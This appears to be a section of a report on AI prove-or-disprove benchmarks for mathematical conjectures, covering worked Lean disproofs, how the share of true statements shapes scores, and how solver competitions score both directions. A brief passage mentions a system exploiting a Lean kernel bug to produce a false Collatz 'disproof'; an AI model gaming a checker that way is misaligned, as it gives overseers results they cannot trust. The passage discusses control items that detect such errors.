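Of the 24 disproofs on the list, 21 use a specific number or object as a counterexample. The other three are general arguments. One of them refutes the claim that there exist 150 evenly spaced numbers, at most 2,025 apart, that each have only prime factors ending in the same digit.

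A few of the 76 proofs, on the other hand, are just finite checks. For example, J. M. Bergot and Robert Israel conjectured that 28,749 is the smallest composite number that divides the number you get by writing its prime factors next to each other. Its prime factors are 3, 7, 37 and 37, and 373,737 = 13 · 28,749. A model proved the conjecture for $13 by checking all smaller numbers.

Most OEIS conjectures claim that something holds for every n, so a disproof is usually a counterexample. Sorting the list by type of theorem, rather than by "proved" and "disproved", would therefore move only a handful of entries. On Bloom's list, those two labels are a much weaker guide to the type of theorem.

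The kind of conjecture seems to matter a lot. Bala's conjectures account for 16 of the proofs and only one disproof, while Zhi-Wei Sun's account for four proofs and seven disproofs. Bala typically conjectures that the difference between two terms of a sequence is divisible by a high power of a prime, and there is often an algebraic reason for such patterns that a proof can use. Many of Sun's conjectures are that every number can be written in a certain way, perhaps with a few listed exceptions. In 2009, for example, Sun conjectured that a particular equation has a solution for every n above 10 except 13, 16 and 992, but a model found another exception, n = 716,993,899.

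People who propose OEIS conjectures usually check small cases first, which removes the easiest counterexamples. In ten of the 21 disproofs that give a specific counterexample, the counterexample involves a number above one million. A conjecture can also fail by a small margin. Bala's one refuted conjecture on the list implies that 7²⁵ divides the difference between two terms of a sequence, but the highest power of 7 that divides it is 7²⁴.

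### Two disproofs compared

The $56 disproof refutes Sun's 2013 conjecture about the sequence A232616. Each number 2^k − k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, leaves a remainder when divided by n. The term a(n) is the first k by which every possible remainder has appeared. For n = 3, the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 12 leave remainders 1, 2, 2 and 0, so a(3) = 4. Sun conjectured that a(n) is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. The third prime is 5, so the limit for n = 3 is 8.

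The conjecture fails narrowly at n = 550,172. The remainder 63,945 doesn't appear in the first 17,135,926 steps, so a(n) is at least 17,135,927. Sun's limit is at most 17,135,926 because the 550,172nd prime is below 8,567,965.

An ordinary program could check this in seconds by running through all 17 million steps. Lean's kernel is much slower at such calculations, and the checker doesn't allow the shortcut of relying on compiled code. So the proof has to get by with less computation:

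- The remainders of 2^k soon repeat every 29,400 steps. At a given position in this cycle, 2^k always leaves the same remainder, so a simple equation determines which k would make 2^k − k leave the remainder 63,945. The proof then shows that none of these k is small enough.
- To bound the 550,172nd prime, the proof runs a prime-counting program inside Lean, along with a proof that the program is correct.
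- It also shows that every remainder appears eventually. This is easy to overlook, but Lean's usual definition gives 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers. If some remainder never appeared, a(n) would therefore be 0, and the conjecture would hold for this n.

Bryle Morga's conjecture about A374265 needed a general argument instead. Start with 1 and multiply by 1, 2, 3 and so on. After each multiplication, you may delete any zeros from the result. The term a(n) is the smallest number you can have after step n. Step 5 gives 120, which you can shorten to 12. Step 6 then gives 72, and step 7 gives 504, which you can shorten to 54. Morga conjectured in 2024 that a(n) stays below some fixed limit. No single value of n can refute this, since the limit could be higher.

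The disproof uses the sum of the digits, which doesn't change when you delete zeros. Step 99 multiplies by 99, and every positive multiple of 99 has a digit sum of at least 18. To prove this, you can split the multiple into two-digit blocks from the right and add them up. For 12,177, this gives 1 + 21 + 77 = 99. The result is always another multiple of 99, and its digit sum is no larger than the original's, because adding numbers never increases their total digit sum. Repeating this eventually gives 99, which has a digit sum of 18.

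A number with a digit sum of at least 18 has at least two digits. Similarly, the number has at least three digits after step 999, at least four after step 9,999, and so on, so no limit exists. A model found and formalized this argument for $5, less than a tenth of the cost of Sun's counterexample.

#### Counterexamples that are hard to check

Several other counterexamples are too large for a direct check in Lean. The prime that refutes Fröhlich's conjecture has 18,662 digits, so the model had to formalize a special primality test. This cost $25 in total.

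Another conjecture, by Giorgos Kalogeropoulos, is that a certain sequence follows a formula based on the Fibonacci numbers from term 3,775 onwards. The disproof shows that the formula contradicts the sequence's definition at term 249,580,077,008. Under the formula, that term would have about 52 billion digits. The disproof avoids writing it out by working with remainders on division by a suitable prime, which kept the cost to $12.

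Sometimes a counterexample is easy to check, and the money probably goes into searching for it. A conjecture of Sun's implied that if you add 31 to each divisor of a whole number and sum the reciprocals of the results, no two numbers give the same sum. This is false, because 5 gives 1/32 + 1/36 = 17/288, and 1,829 gives 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860, which is also 17/288. The disproof cost $25, though you can verify it by hand in a few minutes.

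### Do systems try hard enough to disprove?

A system also has to divide its budget between proving and disproving, and some seem to favour proving. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes how AI agents helped build a Lean library for statistical learning theory. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. In each case, the agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and suggesting ever more drastic rewrites until a human constructed a counterexample. One of the statements used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, a bound that can fail when the curve both rises and falls.

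These are only three cases from one project, and the agent's task was to prove the statements. It might have noticed the problem sooner if a disproof had also counted as success. Still, *AI4SLT* advises checking whether a statement is true if a gap in its proof won't close, and that advice applies to prove-or-disprove tasks as well.

A system that is allowed to submit disproofs can still have instructions that favour proofs. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes the prompt for a prover called h1. h1 may test small cases numerically, but it may switch to a disproof only once it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation. It must not switch just because the proof seems hard, and the prompt describes "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy.

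That's logically correct, and it presumably keeps h1 from attempting many hopeless disproofs. But failing to find a proof is still a reason to spend some time looking for a disproof. The rule works well for statements with small counterexamples, which a numerical test will find. It works less well for a conjecture like Morga's, where no single number is a counterexample, because a system has to start looking for a general disproof before it has one, and the prompt, taken literally, doesn't allow that.

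*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) tries to prove the negation only if the original statement remains unsolved. With a single budget for both sides, this order would make disproofs seem to take more effort than they do, because the total for each one would include a failed attempt at a proof.

Other results are mixed. The GPT models that attempted 200 conjectures in ordinary prose proposed more counterexamples than proofs, but gpt-oss-120b strongly favored "true" when judging algebraic laws.

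A test-maker could measure such a bias by giving a system the same conjectures in two sets of runs, once as written and once negated. Proving or disproving P is logically the same task as proving or disproving "not P", so if the system resolved more of the false conjectures when they were negated, it would mean that the wording had affected where it directed its effort. Each version would need several runs because results vary so much between attempts.

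## Does a gap between the two success rates distort the score?

A system that disproves false statements more often than it proves true ones will score higher on a list with many false statements. The score therefore seems to depend on how many statements are false, which nobody knows for a list of open conjectures.

The dependence is easy to write down. Suppose a list has N items and a fraction π of them (the true share) are true. The system proves a fraction s_T of the true items, its proving rate, and disproves a fraction s_F of the false ones, its disproving rate. It then finds π·s_T·N proofs and (1 − π)·s_F·N disproofs. Dividing the total by N gives the score:

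S = π·s_T + (1 − π)·s_F

The score is a weighted average of the two rates, so it always lies between them. If the rates are equal, π does not affect the score. If the disproving rate is 30 points higher than the proving rate, raising π by ten points lowers the score by three points.

### How two systems can change places

Suppose system A proves 40% of true statements and disproves 20% of false ones, while system B proves 20% and disproves 50%. Their scores depend on the true share as follows:

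| True share π | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The systems tie at π = 0.6, where A's advantage on the true items cancels B's advantage on the false ones (0.2 · π = 0.3 · (1 − π)). A leads above that value and B leads below it, although neither system's abilities have changed. The lead can switch only if each system is better in one direction, because a system with the higher rate in both directions leads at every π.

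Something similar happens with SAT solvers. A SAT solver receives a formula built from true-or-false variables. It must either find values that make the formula true or show that no such values exist. The formula is *satisfiable* if such values exist and *unsatisfiable* if they don't. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, list how many of 400 formulas the leading solvers settled. Subtracting gives the missing entries for the top three:

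| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 173 | 154 | 327 |
| Kissat-public | 163 | 158 | 321 |
| Kissat-VSA | 157 | 160 | 317 |

The order for unsatisfiable formulas is the reverse of the order for satisfiable ones. CaDiCaL-SC2025, the best solver on unsatisfiable formulas with 161, was not in the overall top three.

Still, it would take a very different set of formulas to change the winner. With two and a half times as many unsatisfiable formulas of the same difficulty, Kissat-public would have drawn level with AE-Kissat-MAB. With three times as many, AE-Kissat-MAB would have come last of the three. (The official ranking also takes running time into account, so these figures apply only to the number of formulas settled.)

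### What the counts reveal about π

The results of a run put bounds on π, the share of items that are true. If a system proves P of N items and disproves D, then at least P items are true and at least D are false, so π lies between P/N and 1 − D/N.

This also puts a lower bound on each rate. The proving rate, s_T, is P divided by the number of true items. That number is at most N − D, so s_T is at least P/(N − D). Likewise, the disproving rate, s_F, is at least D/(N − P).

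In one of Adamczewski's runs on the 100 conjectures of *OEIS Open Lite*, a model found 23 proofs and 18 disproofs. The true share is therefore between 0.23 and 0.82, the proving rate is at least 0.28, and the disproving rate is at least 0.23. Within these limits, each possible value of π goes with a different pair of rates:

| True share π | Proving rate | Disproving rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
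| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The model found more proofs than disproofs, but it is better at proving only if π is below 0.56. If π is above 0.56, it is better at disproving.

The top row is hard to believe because it requires all 59 unresolved conjectures to be false. The bottom row requires them all to be true, which is more plausible because people mostly conjecture what they believe. But even a plausible value of π is a guess, and the estimate of the gap depends heavily on it.

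Independent statements, which have neither a proof nor a disproof in Lean, loosen these limits further. Suppose 50 of the 100 conjectures have a proof, 40 have a disproof and 10 are independent. The system has then disproved 18 of the 40 refutable conjectures, a rate of 0.45. If we assumed that all 50 conjectures without a proof were refutable, we would get 0.36. In the extreme case, all 59 unresolved conjectures are independent, and the system has resolved every conjecture that it could have. This is very unlikely for conjectures about whole numbers, but the counts alone don't exclude it.

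Comparing two systems on the same list is much easier because they face the same true items, so the ratio of their proof counts equals the ratio of their proving rates, whatever π is. For example, if a list has 100 items and π = 0.6, and system A finds 24 proofs and 8 disproofs while B finds 12 proofs and 20 disproofs, both score 32. From the counts alone, a reader can tell that A's proving rate is twice B's, that B's disproving rate is two and a half times A's, and that a list with more true statements of the same kind would favour A.

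### What remains after the resolved items are gone

Adamczewski and Bloom plan to drop conjectures that were resolved before a new model's training cutoff, which can change the fraction of conjectures on the list that are true.

Suppose system B attempts 100 items, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. It proves 12 and disproves 20, for a score of 0.32. Removing those 32 items leaves 48 true and 20 false ones, so the true share rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. In general, the true share of the remainder is

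π′ = π(1 − s_T) / (1 − S).

If system A had made the first attempt instead, it would have proved 24 items and disproved 8, leaving 36 true and 32 false items, a true share of 0.53. Two systems with the same score can therefore leave quite different tests. The true share rises if the disproving rate is higher than the proving rate, and falls if it is lower.

For *OEIS Open*, the size of this effect depends on what share of the original conjectures are true, which is unknown. Adamczewski counted 160 of the 492 conjectures as settled, which leaves 332. Suppose 45% of the 160 were disproofs, as the Lite runs suggest. If 60% of the original conjectures are true, then about 62% of the remaining ones are true, which is hardly a change. If 80% of the original conjectures are true, then about 92% of the remaining ones are. In that case the share of false conjectures drops from 20% to 8%, and a model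 that is good at finding counterexamples has far fewer chances to show it.

The remaining items are also harder, because people tend to resolve the easiest true and false statements first. Both success rates should therefore fall even if the system's abilities haven't changed, so a score on the remaining items isn't comparable with an earlier score on the full list.

Running all models on the same remaining conjectures doesn't fully solve the problem. If a new model's training cutoff comes after the solutions to all 17 resolved conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the comparison uses the other 51. GPT-6 Astra's existing benchmark run necessarily scores zero on those, because both of its successes are among the 17. If the new model resolves two of the 51, it looks better than Astra, even though Astra also resolved two when it was tested on all 68. A fairer comparison would use new conjectures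 that were open when both models finished training.

### When the score misleads

S is the exact share of these particular items that the system resolved. The formula contains unknown quantities, but calculating S only requires counting accepted proofs and disproofs. The score is also fair between systems that attempt the same items with the same budget. If B gains more from the false statements than A, it's because B disproves more of them.

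The gap between the rates also depends on how people word the items. Replacing every statement by its negation turns π into 1 − π and swaps the two rates, but the score stays the same. A test-maker could even make the gap disappear by tossing a coin for each item and negating it if the coin lands heads. Take B's 60 true and 40 false items again. On average, the reworded list contains 30 of the original true statements and the negations of 20 false ones, so 50 of its items are true. B proves 6 of the 30 and 10 of the 20, which is 32% of the true items, and its disproving rate is also 32%. B has done the same mathematics as before. (This assumes that the wording doesn't affect how B divides its effort.)

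So a gap doesn't distort the score itself. The trouble begins when people use the score to answer a different question.

One such question is how well a system proves theorems. B scores 32% at π = 0.6 but proves only 20% of the true statements. A mathematician whose conjecture has survived extensive numerical checks probably needs a proof, so the 20% figure is more relevant. For the Lite run with 41 resolutions, the proving rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

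A system's score can also change from one list of conjectures to another because the share of true ones differs. With its rates unchanged, B would score 44% on a list with a true share of 0.2 and 26% on one with a true share of 0.8. But the score always stays between the two rates, so a different true share can't explain every drop. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 44% on *OEIS Open Lite* and zero on Bloom's list. It had found both proofs and disproofs on the Lite set, so both rates there were above zero, and no mixture of them gives a score of zero. Differences in difficulty between lists may well matter more than differences in true share.

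A test-maker can also raise every model's score, and shrink the differences between models, by adding false statements that are easy to refute. Adding 50 such statements to the Lite set would raise Fable 5's score from 44% to 63% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 29% to 53%, if both models refuted all 50. Faulty items have the same effect.

On the Equational Theories Project's 22 million implications, for example, a program that only tries the project's 524 small multiplication tables as counterexamples would score about 60% without proving any implications. A program that proves every true implication but never looks for counterexamples would score 37%.

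### How solver competitions handle the two directions

Competitions for automatic solvers have dealt with two-sided questions for decades. They differ mainly in how much the organizers know about the answers beforehand.

#### Separate divisions

CASC, the annual competition for automated theorem provers, tests proving and disproving in separate divisions. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes the July 2026 competition, which had 23 systems. Three divisions contained only theorems, statements that follow from given axioms. A fourth, which returned after a break, contained non-theorems, mostly statements that don't follow from their axioms. A system could show that a statement doesn't follow by describing a structure that satisfies the axioms but not the statement.

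CASC ranks systems only within a division, by how many problems they solve with an acceptable proof or structure, so nobody has to decide how many non-theorems a theorem is worth. A system that stays out of a division counts as worse on that type of problem than the systems that entered, so its developers can't suggest that it would have won.

The entry list suggests that proving and disproving need different tools. Including demonstration entries, 17 systems took part in the main division for first-order theorems and eight in the one for non-theorems, but only five took part in both. One team entered Prover9 for theorems and Mace4 for non-theorems.

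CASC can sort its problems this way because the organizers know which ones are theorems. Before the competition, they also use this knowledge to test the entrants, giving non-theorems to systems in the theorem divisions and theorems to systems in the non-theorem division. A system that claims to have solved one of these has a bug, and its developers must fix it or withdraw.

Nobody can sort open conjectures into divisions before a run. CASC also prefers problems that at least one system has already solved but that aren't too easy, because a problem that nobody can solve doesn't help rank the entrants. A benchmark of open conjectures has to remove solved items instead, since a language model may have read the solutions. CASC reduces this risk by banning stored solutions and releasing the new version of its problem library only after the competition starts.

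#### Certificates in both directions

The SAT Competition mixes satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so a solver has to find out which kind it has, as in a prove-or-disprove task. The 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* require a certificate for either answer in the Main Track. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is a list of values that make it true, and for an unsatisfiable one, it is a proof that a separate program checks.

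The 2025 results ranked solvers separately on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and also gave a combined ranking. Of the 400 formulas, the organizers knew beforehand that 169 were satisfiable and 169 unsatisfiable, but didn't know the status of the other 62. AE-Kissat-MAB found satisfying values for 173 formulas, so it must have shown at least four of the 62 to be satisfiable. The share of satisfiable formulas was therefore between 43% and 58%, a much narrower range than the 23% to 82% for the Lite run.

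Certificates can make one direction more expensive than the other. Values for the variables are easy to check, but a proof of unsatisfiability can be very long. In 2025, the checking programs had up to 45,000 seconds per formula, nine times as long as the solvers, and Codel and colleagues report that a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. The 2026 Parallel Track, where solvers use many processor cores at once, requires certificates only for satisfiable formulas. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that develops solvers, the group's version with live proof checking did significantly worse there than its winning entry. (The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so the checking may not be the only reason.)

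The same applies to Lean, so a measured gap between proving and disproving includes any difference in how hard the results are to formalize.

#### Problems whose answer nobody knows

SMT-COMP is a competition for solvers of formulas that can also involve numbers, arrays and other data. In 2005, its organizers took responsibility for determining every answer beforehand. Solvers earned one point for a correct answer, lost eight for a wrong "unsatisfiable" and lost four for a wrong "satisfiable".

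The current rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) allow problems of unknown status. In the main track, the Single Query Track, either answer to such a problem counts as correct. But if two solvers disagree and neither has made a mistake on the problems of known status, the organizers remove the problem from the results.

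This rule works without an answer key, but a solver gets the point for a wrong answer if no other reliable solver contradicts it. If one does, neither solver gets the point, even though one of them is right. A prove-or-disprove task avoids both problems by requiring a proof, but it gives no credit for a correct answer without one.

SMT-COMP also publishes a "sat score" and an "unsat score" beside the overall score in this track. In the 2026 Parallel Track, for example, SAtRes's solver Bitwuzllob led the overall ranking for unsatisfiable problems but came third for satisfiable ones.

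### What to report besides the score

Reporting the numbers of proofs, disproofs and total items is the most useful addition and also the easiest. Readers can use these counts to work out the limits on π and to compare two systems on proofs and disproofs separately. Adamczewski already splits the results this way.

Reporting the cost of proofs and disproofs separately also helps. On *OEIS Open*, most disproofs probably cost less than most proofs, so a smaller budget would have produced fewer resolutions, with a larger share of disproofs among them. Separate curves for the number of proofs and disproofs found by each level of spending would show this. SMT-COMP similarly rescores its 20-minute runs with a 24-second limit.

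The cost of failed attempts can't be divided between proving and disproving, because nobody knows whether the statements they tested were true or false. "Cost per disproof" can therefore mean only the average cost of successful disproofs, and the report should say so. The cost including failures can be calculated only for the whole list.

#### Logical form

The labels "proof" and "disproof" depend on how a statement is worded, so a report should also classify each statement by its logical form, such as whether a single example could prove it, refute it or do neither.

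The solver competitions need almost no sorting, because "satisfiable" always means that certain values exist. Someone has to sort Lean statements, and a superficial reading can misclassify them. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture looks mixed, although a single number could refute it.

A test-maker can determine the logical form of every item before the run, including items that stay unresolved, but can't do the same for truth. Suppose 100 items include 70 that a single counterexample each would refute if they were false. If a system resolves 28 of those 70, its success rate for that class is exactly 40%. The same calculation isn't possible for the true items, because no one knows how many there are while some items remain unresolved.

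#### Control items

A test-maker can estimate the proving and disproving rates directly by mixing in statements already known to be true or false. The system shouldn't be able to tell these controls from the open conjectures, and their solutions must not be in its training data. Unpublished results would be suitable, with some negated so that the controls include both true and false statements.

Suppose the model with 23 proofs and 18 disproofs also proves 46% of the true controls and disproves 36% of the false ones. If the controls are as hard as the conjectures, about 23/0.46 = 50 conjectures are true and 18/0.36 = 50 are false. The two estimates add up to 100, which is the total number of conjectures.

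Now suppose the rates on the controls are 80% and 70%. The estimates are then 29 true conjectures and 26 false ones, which leaves 45 of the 100 unaccounted for. Either many conjectures are independent or, far more likely, the controls were too easy, since people have already settled every control and none of the conjectures. A total far below 100 shows that the controls don't match the conjectures in difficulty, but a total of 100 doesn't prove that they do, because an overestimate of one count can cancel an underestimate of the other.

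Controls also help catch errors, much like CASC's tests before the competition. If a checker accepts a disproof of a known theorem, there is an error in the checker, the kernel or the Lean statement. For example, a system that used the kernel bug behind the false Collatz "disproof" on every item would soon "disprove" a true control.

#### Uncertainty

Adamczewski gives each score with a margin of one standard error, √(S(1 − S)/N), which is about five percentage points for 41 resolutions out of 100. The margins for the 23 proofs and the 18 disproofs are each about four points, so they are proportionally larger than the margin for the total. The difference of five between the two counts is therefore weak evidence that a similar list would also produce more proofs than disproofs.

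The formula works badly for very low scores. GPT-6 Astra's score of 2 out of 68 is 3%, and the formula gives it a margin of two points, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. For the four models that resolved nothing, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with a success rate of up to about 5% could plausibly have had the same result.

Both methods also assume that the items are unrelated. Adamczewski and Bloom note that seven of their problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and that a single insight could conceivably settle all seven. One discovery about colouring the plane could produce a proof and two disproofs across the three linked Hadwiger–Nelson items. The 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open* concern 444 sequences, so some sequences appear more than once. Related items tend to succeed or fail together, which makes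 the true margin wider than the one the formula gives. CASC limits this effect by capping the number of very similar problems. If a category has 100 problems and draws on four large groups of similar ones, at most 20 can come from any one group.

Comparisons between systems can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because strong models resolve many of the same items. Fable 5 resolved 44 conjectures on the Lite set, and Claude Opus 4.8 had also resolved 35 of them in its run on the full list. Suppose another system resolves 38 of the 100 Lite conjectures, including 35 of Fable 5's 44. Fable 5 alone then resolves nine items and the other system alone resolves three, so they differ on only 12. The standard error of Fable 5's six-point lead is about 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 if the systems had attempted separate samples of 100. Readers need to know which items each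 system resolved to calculate this, so a benchmark should publish results for each item.
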